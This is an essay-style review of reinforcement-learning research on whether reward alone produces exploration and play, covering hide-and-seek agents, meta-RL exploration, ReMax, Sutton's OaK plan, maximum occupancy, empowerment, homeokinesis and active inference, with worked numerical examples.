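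An early complaint, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), was that the hypothesis is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that its supporters keep asserting it without specific evidence. The complaint has some merit. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that someone could write a reward to produce any behaviour, but they make the stronger claim that abilities arise from rewards chosen for other purposes. They don't say how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments. The hypothesis is easier to test on one behaviour at a time. For exploration, it predicts that a capable agent will explore if and only if doing so raises its total reward.

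Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object instead to the reward being a single number. Animals need food, water, company and safety, and a designer who adds these up with fixed weights rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose an agent can spend its day in three ways. Foraging all day scores 1 for food and 0 for safety, hiding all day scores 0 and 1, and a cautious mixture scores 0.4 on both. With a weight of $w$ on food and $1-w$ on safety, the mixture is always worth 0.4, while the better of the two extremes is worth at least 0.5. No weights will therefore make the agent choose the mixture, even if a day without food or without safety would be fatal.

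They also argue from changing priorities. Water is worth more to a thirsty animal, so the amount of food it would give up for water keeps changing. This seems less of a problem for a single reward number. Silver and colleagues count the agent's body as part of its environment, so the reward can depend on how thirsty the body is. The agent with the battery, whose preference reversed at a charge of 0.6, also needed only one scale of worth.

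Vamplew and colleagues make a better case about learning. An agent that receives separate rewards for food and water can learn about water while it is hungry, and use that knowledge as soon as it gets thirsty. An agent that receives only their sum cannot readily do this. They concede that an agent with one reward might develop internal rewards of its own, much as evolution gave animals a taste for nutrients, but they think it is more practical for engineers to design several rewards from the start.

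### Forts, ramps and a single goal

Both of these papers argue from examples. The best-known experiment on how much one simple reward can produce predates both. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, the hiders got 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Their world contained boxes, ramps and walls, but they got no reward for touching them. For the first 40 per cent of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team got any reward, so the hiders had time to prepare.

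The teams went through six stages. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing from the ramp onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while it held the box it was standing on. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building anything.

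The designers supplied grabbing and locking as actions, but they did not supply, name or reward box-riding, so it clearly counts as emergent. The reward alone did not produce it, though. Each team's new strategy gave the other team a new problem, and fewer stages appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the rooms and objects less. They also compared hide-and-seek with curiosity rewards as preparation for new tasks. On several tests, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster or performed better in the end, but the differences were modest.

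Unlike children, who play hide-and-seek for fun, these agents played it for reward. The hiders built their shelters during a period when they earned nothing, but every shelter helped the team earn reward later. Finding out whether they also liked building would require observing them in a world without seekers.

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, used even less than a team reward. They showed a simulated robot arm one example of the goal, such as a block in a certain place, and gave it no other reward or guidance. The arm learned by a contrastive method, which trains a network to tell states that followed an action from states picked at random. It then chose the actions that seemed most likely to lead to the goal. It learned to move its hand, then to push the block and then to pick it up, before it had ever reached the goal. Liu and colleagues said they had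 no clear theory of why this worked so well.

### Why a greedy agent should explore

In hide-and-seek, opponents kept changing the problem, but exploration can increase reward even in a world that stays the same. For example, an agent may have to choose between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent knows only that the probability of 1 is 0.3. With only one trial, the agent should choose A, because B's expected reward is only 0.3.

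With $n$ trials and a memory, the agent can try B once and then keep whichever option is better. With probability 0.3, B pays 1 and the agent collects $n$ in total. With probability 0.7, B pays 0, so the agent wastes one trial and earns 0.5 on each of the others. Its expected total is

$$0.3n + 0.7 \times 0.5\,(n-1) = 0.65n - 0.35$$

An agent that always chooses A gets a total reward of $0.5n$ over $n$ trials. Exploring yields less than this over two trials (0.95 against 1), but more over three (1.6 against 1.5) and much more over thirty (19.15 against 15). So with three or more trials, exploring earns more reward, even though the agent is never rewarded for learning.

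This works only if the same B stays for more than one trial, since otherwise the result of one try would be useless for the next. The agent must also remember the result and care about future trials. If it cared only about the current trial, it would choose A every time, because trying B always looks like a loss of 0.2.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent trained only to maximise reward learns to explore under three conditions they call recurring structure, memory and long-horizon credit assignment. They used meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many related tasks and so learns how to learn within each new one. Earlier researchers had already trained agents to explore this way, but Rentschler and Roberts wanted to know which conditions this exploration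 depends on.

Rentschler and Roberts used two tasks. In one, the agent chose between three options, each with its own unknown probability of giving a reward. In the other, Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and gets more reward the faster it arrives. Each version of a task lasted for a random number of episodes, 30 on average, before a new one replaced it. The agent was a language model, Llama 3.2, adapted to read a record of recent actions, observations and rewards and to estimate the value of each possible action. In the results below, 0 is the average score of random behaviour and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the answer. Memory is measured in tokens, the units in which a language model reads its input.

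| Condition | Three options | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes per version on average, memory of 1,024 tokens | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 3 episodes per version on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| A new version every episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

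With all three conditions in place, the agent did better on the three options than Thompson sampling, an established exploration method, which scored 0.614. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate of each option's reward from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then picks the option with the highest estimate. Rentschler and Roberts give this result little weight because Thompson sampling is meant for much longer runs.

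They conclude that exploration vanishes without repetition or memory. But they mostly measured exploration by the reward it brought in, so the conclusion is less secure than it looks in the table. If the three options change after every choice, no agent can beat random behaviour on average, whether it explores or not. An agent with very little memory could explore as much as before and still score badly, because it would forget what it had found. The results show that exploration is useful only with both repetition and memory, but they are weaker evidence that the agent stopped exploring when either was missing.

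In the third condition, the agent got no credit for later episodes, yet its score on the three options barely fell. This is surprising because the agent had no reason to gather information for later episodes and should have behaved like the one that always chooses A. Its choices varied at first and became more predictable with experience. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the network's estimates depend on accidental details of the record it reads, and so behave like random draws from what the agent believes, much as in Thompson sampling. In the two-option example, such an agent would have a 30 per cent chance on each trial of guessing that B gives a reward of 1 and trying it. Without planning ahead, it would have a 97 per cent chance of trying B within ten trials. This explanation fits the results, but they have not proved it. Such exploration seems to work less well when it takes several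 steps in a row, because on Frozen Lake the score dropped from 0.670 to 0.408.

The agent's exploration on Frozen Lake was also fairly clumsy. In ten runs on one grid, it learned to avoid holes, which accounted for about 9 per cent of its steps in the first three episodes and 0.2 per cent from the eighth episode on. Yet in those later episodes it spent 73 per cent of its steps on the starting square and the one below. Rentschler and Roberts report that some agents wasted time walking into walls.

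The starting point was also more complex than the objective. Llama had already learned from a large amount of text, and its training data for these tasks came from agents that picked their actions uniformly at random. It therefore never had to find the rewards by its own exploration, only to learn which parts of the variety supplied by the designers were worth repeating. The finding that a reward-maximising agent can learn when to explore still stands, but random exploration was one of the ground rules.

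### Rewarding the best of several tries

Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, changed the objective itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores a policy by the average result of a single try. Their objective, ReMax, scores it by the best of $M$ tries:

$$J^{M}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \Pi}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{A_1,\dots,A_M \sim \pi}\big[\max(\mu_{A_1},\dots,\mu_{A_M})\big]\Big]$$

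Here $\Pi$ stands for the agent's beliefs about the options' rewards, $\mu$ is one set of rewards drawn from those beliefs, and $A_1$ to $A_M$ are the actions the policy $\pi$ picks. With $M=1$ this is the ordinary objective.

In the two-option example, let $p$ be the probability that the agent picks B, and let $M=2$. If B pays 1, the best of two tries is 1 unless both tries are A. If B pays 0, the best is 0.5 unless both tries are B. So

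$$J^{2}(p) = 0.3\,\big[1 - 0.5(1-p)^2\big] + 0.7 \times 0.5\,(1-p^2)$$

This peaks at 0.545 when $p=0.3$, compared with 0.5 for always choosing A. With three tries, the best $p$ rises to about 0.4. The agent mixes its choices because a second try of the same option can't improve on the first. Once B's reward is known, the agent no longer needs to hedge, so the best policy is to choose the better option every time.

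The usual alternative is a bonus for policy entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choices are. The designers add this entropy $H(\pi)$ to the reward with some weight $\tau$:

$$J_{\text{entropy}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[r] + \tau H(\pi)$$

The best policy then picks each option with a probability proportional to $\exp(\bar{r}/\tau)$, where $\bar{r}$ is the option's average payoff. With $\tau = 0.2$, the agent starts by choosing B 27 per cent of the time, which is close to the rate under ReMax. But if B turns out to pay nothing, the agent will still choose it about 8 per cent of the time, however long it runs. The agent would also choose an option 27 per cent of the time if it knew that the option always paid 0.3, even though it could learn nothing from it. Under ReMax, it would never choose that option. Nishimori and colleagues make the same point with an option whose average payoff stays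 fixed while its best possible payoff grows. Once that best payoff exceeds the safe option's, an agent using ReMax chooses the option more often as the best payoff grows, while an agent using the entropy bonus keeps choosing it at the same rate.

In a longer task, an agent usually can't try again from the same situation. Nishimori and colleagues therefore have it learn to estimate what each action would lead to, and they calculate the best of several tries from those estimates. They also allow the number of tries, written $m$, to be fractional, and got their best results on four small arcade games with $m$ between 1.2 and 1.4.

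Nishimori and colleagues ran their larger test in Craftax, an expanded version of Crafter, the game in which Lidayan and colleagues compared curious agents with people. They trained each agent for a billion steps and averaged the results of five runs.

| Training objective | Percentage of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 9.31 |
| Task reward and curiosity bonus | 9.62 |
| Task reward and entropy bonus | 11.66 to 11.85 |
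| Task reward, curiosity bonus and entropy bonus | 11.68 |
| ReMax, $m = 1.2$ | 11.87 |
| ReMax, $m = 1.4$ | 10.79 |

ReMax matched the entropy bonus but did not beat it, since the 0.02-point difference between them is much smaller than the variation between runs. ReMax also needs tuning, because a small increase in $m$ lowered its score by about one point. No agent reached 12 per cent of the maximum.

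The table also provides a fairer test of designed curiosity than Haber and colleagues' comparison with random action. Agents with and without a curiosity bonus both learned from the task reward, and the bonus added only 0.31 points. Results with the bonus alone varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.54, so the gain could easily be chance. The test covers only one kind of curiosity in one game, but it suggests a competent agent with a task reward may gain little from a curiosity bonus.

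Whether exploration emerges under ReMax is debatable. The method adds no exploration bonus, but Nishimori and colleagues chose this objective because it encourages exploration, and they describe $m$ as a way to control how much. The exploration they observed in these larger tasks also looked more random than directed. This may be partly because a higher $m$ slows learning. If the agent has already learned that one option gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, and $p$ is now its probability of choosing the better one, the objective becomes $1-(1-p)^m$. For $m$ above 1, this flattens out as $p$ approaches 1, so the agent takes longer to settle on the better option and keeps trying the worse one in the meantime. This adds variety to its behaviour without directing it towards what is uncertain.

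### Agents that set their own problems

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is enough*, has since proposed an agent that pursues a single reward by setting itself many smaller problems. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) presented the design, whose name is short for "options and knowledge", as an answer to an industry that had lost its way. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* lists five steps. The agent constructs a feature, which picks out some aspect of its situation. It makes a subtask from the feature, then learns an option, a way of acting with a rule for when to stop, that solves the subtask. It then learns a model of what the option leads to and uses the model to plan.

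In the room of blocks, the feature might be "one block is on top of another". The agent would set itself the problem of stacking blocks, practise until it could, learn that a stack of three reaches the shelf, and use this the next time there was something on the shelf. For a while it would be stacking blocks without receiving any reward. Sutton said in a lecture, reported by the MIT student newspaper The Tech (2026), that an agent must be able to become more complex while it runs, as well as learn.

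An OaK agent's behavior would be partly designed and partly emergent. Its designers build in a tendency to set itself problems other than getting the reward, as in Oudeyer's robot with the joysticks. But they don't choose the problems, and they don't reward novelty or learning. The agent is supposed to rank its features, make subtasks out of the best ones and keep track of how useful everything has been. If it took up stacking, that particular interest would be emergent, even though the habit of taking things up was designed.

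So far this is a plan. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said he had "a vision and inklings" of how all the steps could work. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company called Oak Lab to build it. Sutton also claimed that nobody in the field has yet shown an agent that learns a model of its world and then plans with it. Javed then narrowed the claim to models based on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself, which are the kind OaK depends on.

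### When there is nothing left to learn

All this exploration is instrumental, so it should stop once the agent has found out what it needs. In the two-option example, the agent tries B once and then has no reason to experiment again. The experiments mostly support this. Rentschler and Roberts saw some agents find the goal early by chance and then stop exploring. Under ReMax, the best policy settles on one option when the uncertainty is gone, and Liu and colleagues' robot arm explored less once it could reach its goal reliably. By the same logic, an agent in the room of blocks would find out what the blocks are good for and then ignore them unless it needed something from the shelf.

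Sutton and Javed would answer that an agent never runs out of things to learn. In the Sequoia Capital interview they argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so the agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs. The agent in the two-option example also has to keep learning if B's payoff can change. Suppose the payoff has a one in ten chance of being redrawn before each trial, without the agent being told. An agent that has settled on A should then try B again occasionally, because B may have become the better option. This is a good reason to expect exploration to continue outside small test worlds, but not a reason to expect play, because an agent that keeps checking B is still working for its reward.

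The block-stacking would count as play only if the agent kept doing it, repeatedly and in varying ways, after it had stopped being useful. By then the agent would already know how the blocks behave, and stacking them would bring it no more reward, now or later. It would also have to be free to do something else, or nothing at all.

Ordinary reward could lead to this if habits and learned values outlast their use. A trained agent usually chooses by its estimates of future reward, and these can be out of date. Silver and colleagues point out that such estimates act as secondary signals that drive further learning. In the standard method, the agent adjusts the value $V(s)$ of a state a little each time it moves on to the next state $s'$:

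$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big]$$

Suppose a finished tower used to bring a reward of 1, so its learned value is 1, and the designers then remove the reward. Nothing of value now follows a tower, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ each new tower reduces the learned value by a tenth. After seven towers, the value is still 0.48. If the best alternative is worth 0.1, the agent will build 22 useless towers before it switches to something else. If the designers freeze the agent after training, the value stays at 1 and the agent keeps building towers.

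These towers meet Burghardt's first criterion because they contribute nothing. They arguably also meet the second, because the agent no longer builds them to get something else. They fit the other criteria less well. A leftover habit tends to repeat whatever used to be rewarded, so the agent would keep building the same tall tower next to the same empty shelf, more like a caged animal pacing than a kitten playing.

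The habit might be more varied in an agent trained in many different rooms. Neural networks also tend to give similar values to similar situations, so an agent that had learned to value towers of blocks might try building a tower of cups, which it had never been rewarded for. That would be closer to the behavior of the dolphins that blow bubbles when there are no fish.

An experimenter could test whether the agent builds towers out of habit by removing the reward, letting the agent keep learning, and counting the towers. If it is habit, the agent should build fewer and fewer, roughly as fast as the learned value falls. If it keeps building at a steady rate and keeps changing the design, the old reward can't be the whole explanation.

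## The case that one general principle of activity is enough

An agent that explores only to earn reward should stop exploring once it knows where the reward is, but many animals continue. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, cite rats that explore mazes when they could stay in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish that keep moving although every place is equally rewarding and there is prey nearby. Most theories treat movement as a way to get food, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose that animals eat in order to keep moving.

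On this view, an agent needs only one principle about how it relates to its possible futures, without a set task or a list of drives. Hunger, caution and curiosity should then follow as ways of serving that principle. One argument for this view is that an agent with several goals needs something to decide which one to pursue now. If a higher goal decides, the same question arises at that level. A single objective that never switches off ends this regress, while drives such as thirst can come and go under it.

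Supporters disagree about what the agent should seek in its future. The main candidates are variety, control, a balance between sensitivity and predictability, and minimal surprise.

### Maximum occupancy

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, chose variety. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent makes its future actions and states as varied as it can, and it measures variety by entropy:

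$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha H(A\mid s_t) + \beta H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $H(A\mid s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state $s_t$, and $H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the entropy of the next state after it takes action $a_t$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each entropy counts, and $\gamma$ discounts later entropy as it discounts later reward.

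In a room with four exits, an agent that uses each exit a quarter of the time has a choice entropy of $-4 \times \tfrac14 \ln \tfrac14 = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. In a room with one exit it has no choice, and the entropy is $-1 \times \ln 1 = 0$. If nothing else is at stake, the agent prefers the room with four exits.

The preference can reverse when the agent's battery is low. Suppose it must choose between two doors and has power for five more steps. The first door leads to rooms with four exits each but no charger. The second leads to a corridor with only one way forward for two steps, then to a charger and an endless supply of rooms with four exits. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the first door is worth $\ln 4 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) \approx 5.7$. The second yields nothing for two steps but is worth $0.81 \times \ln 4 / (1 - 0.9) \approx 11.2$ in total.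 The best policy picks each door with a probability proportional to $\exp(\gamma V)$, where $V$ is the value of what lies behind it. The agent therefore takes the corridor to the charger more than 99 per cent of the time, although its objective has no term for charging.

The agent avoids death for the same reason. A dead agent can only stay dead, so its entropy is 0 forever.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues justify their choice of entropy with three conditions on how to measure a path's variety. An unlikely path must count for more than a likely one, the measure must change smoothly with probability, and the variety of a long path must be the sum of the variety of its parts. They prove that only a multiple of $-\ln p$ meets these conditions. For example, two steps with a probability of ¼ each have a joint probability of 1/16, and $\ln 16$ is twice $\ln 4$.

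Most of their experiments set $\beta$ to 0, so the objective is only the entropy bonus that engineers often add to a task reward.

### Mice, poles and quadrupeds

The first test used a grid of four rooms with a small food source in each. The occupancy agent lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. It built up its energy and visited all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food lingered near one source, and an agent that moved at random starved. When the occupancy agent's energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation.

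In the second test, the agent was a "mouse" with a home, a food source and an obstacle, and a simulated cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. A comparison agent earned 1 for every step it stayed alive, and took random actions at a rate that made its average lifespan match the mouse's. It also lured the cat around the obstacle, but about 90 per cent of its circuits were clockwise, while the mouse went in each direction almost equally often.

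The third agent controlled a cart with a pole hinged on top and "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. An agent rewarded for survival kept the pole almost upright. The occupancy agent continually swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. A simulated four-legged robot, which died if it fell over or rose too high, learned to walk around and sometimes to jump and spin. When the researchers gave it an energy supply and put food far away, it went straight to the food and only then began to wander.

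They say these behaviours look playful to the human eye. *Emergent Playful and Exploratory Behavior from the Maximum Occupancy Principle* (2024) extends the claim to objects, reporting that agents were drawn to things they could play with or use as tools to reach more of the space. This fits the formula if an object adds to what the agent can do, as a block does when the agent can lift, turn and drop it.

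Another experiment gave the agent a pet that moved at random and a lever that opened or closed a fence around it. The fence was open about half the time with $\beta = 0$ and almost always with $\beta = 1$. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call the result with $\beta = 1$ a basic form of altruism. That seems too generous, because the pet's position was part of the state whose entropy the agent was maximising. The agent would have done the same for an inanimate object that moved at random.

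*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) adds evidence about changing preferences. Its agent lived on a five-by-five grid with food sources in opposite corners, and had to visit a source to find out whether it held food. The agent's energy ranged from 0 to 30. Above about 15, it roamed and often switched between the corners, and below that it headed for food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote specified only how energy is lost and gained, and the level at which the agent's preference reversed followed from those rules, whereas the designers in the earlier example of the charger and the blocks specified how the value of charging depended on the battery.

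### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what the agent later observes. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the idea was to unify drives as different as gathering money, leading a gang and keeping a healthy blood sugar level, since each leaves an organism able to do more. The usual formula, as *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) gives it, is

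$$\mathfrak{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(a^n;\, s_{t+n} \mid s_t)$$

Here $a^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much an observer learns about the later state $S'$ from knowing the actions $A$. It equals $H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$. The first term is large if the agent can reach many states, and the second is small if the agent can predict which one it will reach.

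Four control panels show how this differs from maximum occupancy. The values are for a single press, with natural logarithms throughout.

| Panel | Entropy of the choice | Entropy of the result, given the choice | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One button, one digit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four buttons, each with its own digit | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Four buttons, all with the same digit | 1.39 | 0 | 0 |
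| Four buttons, a random one of four digits | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

An occupancy agent with $\beta = 0$ values the last three panels equally. With $\beta = 1$ it prefers the random one, so it can be drawn to static much as some curious agents are, unless it plans far enough ahead to account for its need for food. An empowered agent values only the panel where its choice makes a predictable difference.

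If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. An agent that can step in four directions or stay put can reach 13 squares within two steps from the middle of a large grid, but only 6 from a corner. An agent that maximizes empowerment should therefore move to the middle. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put one in their four rooms, it repeatedly went to the middle of a room, left for food when its energy ran low, and came back.

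The best demonstration is the pole on the cart. An upright pole is unstable, so slightly different pushes soon lead to very different positions, and empowerment is highest when the pole is upright. The agent therefore balances the pole without being rewarded for it. But it then keeps the pole near upright with small corrections.

This is because the formula scores a state by the maximum over possible behaviour, which, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out, does not predict what anyone will do there. An agent can be highly empowered and never use its options. Even an agent that does use them may, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, stay in a small area and switch between the many states within reach. The people who explored Crafter well both had options and used them, but the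 formula does not guarantee that an agent will. In a room of blocks, an empowered agent might collect the blocks, arrange them within easy reach and leave them there.

### Homeokinesis and the playful machine

The physicist Ralf Der and his colleague Georg Martius used a principle called homeokinesis to make robots move without goals, and described the results in *The Playful Machine* (2012). Homeokinesis is meant to keep a body moving in ways it can predict, whereas homeostasis keeps a body's state steady.

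The robot has a small controller that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and a model that predicts the next reading. Let $\xi$ be the prediction error, and let $L$ be the sensitivity of the loop, meaning how much a small change in the present reading changes the next one. For a robot with one sensor and one motor, the controller adjusts itself, moment by moment, to reduce

$$E = \left(\frac{\xi}{L}\right)^2$$

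The fraction $\xi/L$ is the change in the earlier reading that would have accounted for the error. With many sensors, $L$ becomes a matrix and the robot uses the inverse of $L$.

A robot that barely responds to its sensors might have $L = 0.1$ and, because there is always some noise, an error of $\xi = 0.1$. Then $E = 1$. If the controller becomes responsive enough to raise $L$ to 1 with the same error, $E$ falls to 0.01, so the robot starts to amplify its own small movements. If $L$ rises to 2 and the motion becomes so wild that the error reaches 0.4, $E$ goes back up to 0.04. The robot settles in between, in movement that is lively but still mostly predictable. According to *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026), a robot that maximised only sensitivity would behave chaotically, while one that maximised only predictability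 would keep still.

A wheeled robot following this rule drives in lines and circles, turns on the spot, and reacts to its surroundings. The rule needs only the number of sensors and motors, so it works for any body, and the 2026 project used it to try out robot designs that no engineer had planned. But the project also selected designs by how much of an environment they explored, so selection partly explains why its final robots explore as they do.

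The most striking demonstration comes from a later learning rule in the same line of work. In a video accompanying *A novel plasticity rule can explain the development of sensorimotor intelligence* (2015), a humanoid robot lies on the floor and makes small movements, which grow into a coordinated motion and slowly adapt to the floor. About four and a half minutes in, the robot is crawling steadily, although it received no reward for crawling or for covering any distance.

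These robots provide evidence that much of the organisation an observer might credit to a goal can come from a body and the floor it moves on. They don't plan, so they aren't choosing between futures as an occupancy agent does. They also have no reason to return to an activity, and can hardly be said to prefer one.

### Active inference and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from the opposite intuition. Living things survive by staying within a narrow range of conditions, so an organism should avoid surprise. Surprise here is a technical term, $-\ln p(o \mid m)$, where $p(o \mid m)$ is the probability of an observation $o$ under the organism's model $m$ of the world. Organisms usually can't calculate it directly, so the theory has them reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise:

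$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(h)\,\|\,p(h)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ln p(o \mid h)\big] \;\ge\; -\ln p(o \mid m)$$

This is the variational free energy. $Q(h)$ is what the agent now believes about the hidden state of the world, $p(h)$ is what it believed before the observation, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. The agent reduces $F$ by finding beliefs that fit the observation and differ no more than necessary from its earlier ones.

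Active inference extends this to action. The agent picks the action with the lowest expected free energy, which for a single step is

$$G(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s' \mid a)\,\|\,P^{*}(s')\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(o \mid s')\big]$$

The first term, called risk, is the gap between the states the action would lead to and the states the agent prefers, $P^*$. The second, called ambiguity, is how unreliable the agent's observations would be in the states the action would lead to.

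The standard objection is that an organism that avoids surprise should find a dark room and stay there. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who says the limited appeal of this choice shows that "There's more to life than that."

Defenders answer that surprise always depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of an organism's states from their entropy given its model. If an agent's model predicts that it will be in the light 90 per cent of the time, the surprise of a moment in the dark is $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$ and that of a moment in the light is only $-\ln 0.9 = 0.1$, so the agent should leave the dark room. An animal that expects to be in the dark 90 per cent of the time should stay, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment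 systems* allows that a bat might do so.

A different answer is that disorder arrives by itself, so an agent has to work to keep its surroundings predictable. Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, observes that people build cities and supply them with food, water and heat to shield themselves from surprise. The need to keep things predictable would give an agent in a dark room with a leaking roof a reason to go and fix the leak, but perhaps no reason to do anything else.

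The first answer works, but it depends on the preferences $P^*$ to make the agent leave the dark room. The ambiguity term in the formula for $G$ cannot do this, because a room that always looks black is perfectly unambiguous. Natural selection can supply the preferences in animals, along with an aversion to thirst or low blood sugar. In a machine, the designers supply them, and an expectation of light, warmth and company begins to look like the list of drives that the principle was supposed to replace.

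*Active inference* (2019) points out that agents can also learn their preferences by updating $P^*$ from experience. Changing preferences would then follow naturally from the theory. But an agent that learned to prefer whatever it usually observed would learn to prefer dark rooms if it grew up in one.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested an active inference agent whose only built-in preference was to avoid running out of energy. In its strictest form, the agent settled beside one food source, where it had energy and reliable observations, and survived for a long time. This fits an earlier proof by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues that, in a deterministic world, such an agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive.

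Making the agent's choices more random increased its roaming and shortened its life. When its choices were about as random as the occupancy agent's and the two lived about equally long, it travelled between the food sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 times for the occupancy agent. Moreno-Bote helped invent the maximum occupancy principle, and the small grid suits it because the only uncertainty is at the food. He and Mylonas expect active inference agents to explore more widely in worlds with more to find out. Their comparison with empowerment is weaker still, because the empowered agent looked only five steps ahead and the two food sources were eight steps apart.

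### Play as a fast fall in error

Active inference has also produced an account of play, mostly to explain why people enjoy it. According to *Mastering uncertainty*, which deals with video games, what feels good is reducing prediction error faster than expected. In its simplest form, the feeling is

$$\text{valence} = \text{actual rate of error reduction} - \text{expected rate}$$

Suppose a child expects her error at stacking blocks to fall by 0.1 per try, and it falls by 0.2. The valence is the difference, 0.1, and she enjoys herself. After a while she expects 0.2, so the same rate of improvement produces a valence of zero, and she looks for something harder or builds the tower on a cushion. She may also create uncertainty to resolve it, which a person in a dark room could not do.

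This resembles the learning progress reward in Oudeyer's robots. But a robot with that reward would keep stacking as long as its error kept falling by 0.2, whereas this account predicts that the child would get bored. *Mastering uncertainty* compares the effect to a treadmill. *The Radically Embodied Conscious Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* treats boredom as a punishing counterpart to curiosity that sets in when an organism can predict its rewards almost perfectly.

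This is an attractive account of human play, and it explains the crooked tower better than maximum occupancy does. Whether it follows from avoiding surprise is less clear. The formula for $G$ contains no expected rate of improvement, so the agent's designer would have to add one. The agent would then have a designed drive like those in Oudeyer's robots, and its restlessness would be part of the ground rules.

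### Is rewarding variety the same as designing it?

The same objection applies to the other principles, and most directly to maximum occupancy, which rewards an agent for varied choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that their theory captures the variability of behaviour "by taking it as a principle". Variety in the agent's actions therefore cannot count as emergent.

Their best reply is that the principle contains no term for play, food, cats or poles. With $\beta = 0$, the agent on the cart was rewarded for varying its pushes but not for varying the angle of the pole. There was also no separate reward for going to the food or circling the obstacle. An agent that picked every action at random would have made the most varied choices possible at each step, but it would soon have died. The principle determines how much the agent can vary its actions, and when, and still survive.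 That is a real achievement, and the results do seem to be emergent in the sense used here.

But the principle did not do this alone. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that internal states such as energy, and fatal states such as starving, are critical for interesting behaviour. They note that the best policy in an open space with no such limits is a random walk, so an occupancy agent without hunger, walls or death would not play. In the pole experiment, the designers decided that 36 degrees was fatal, and a limit of 5 degrees would have left little room to dance. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, treats active inference and maximum occupancy as versions of the same thing. In both, a designer supplies the constraint that keeps the agent alive, and as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote summarise Kiefer, the two differ mainly in whether that constraint is written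 into the agent's preferences or left implicit in its world.

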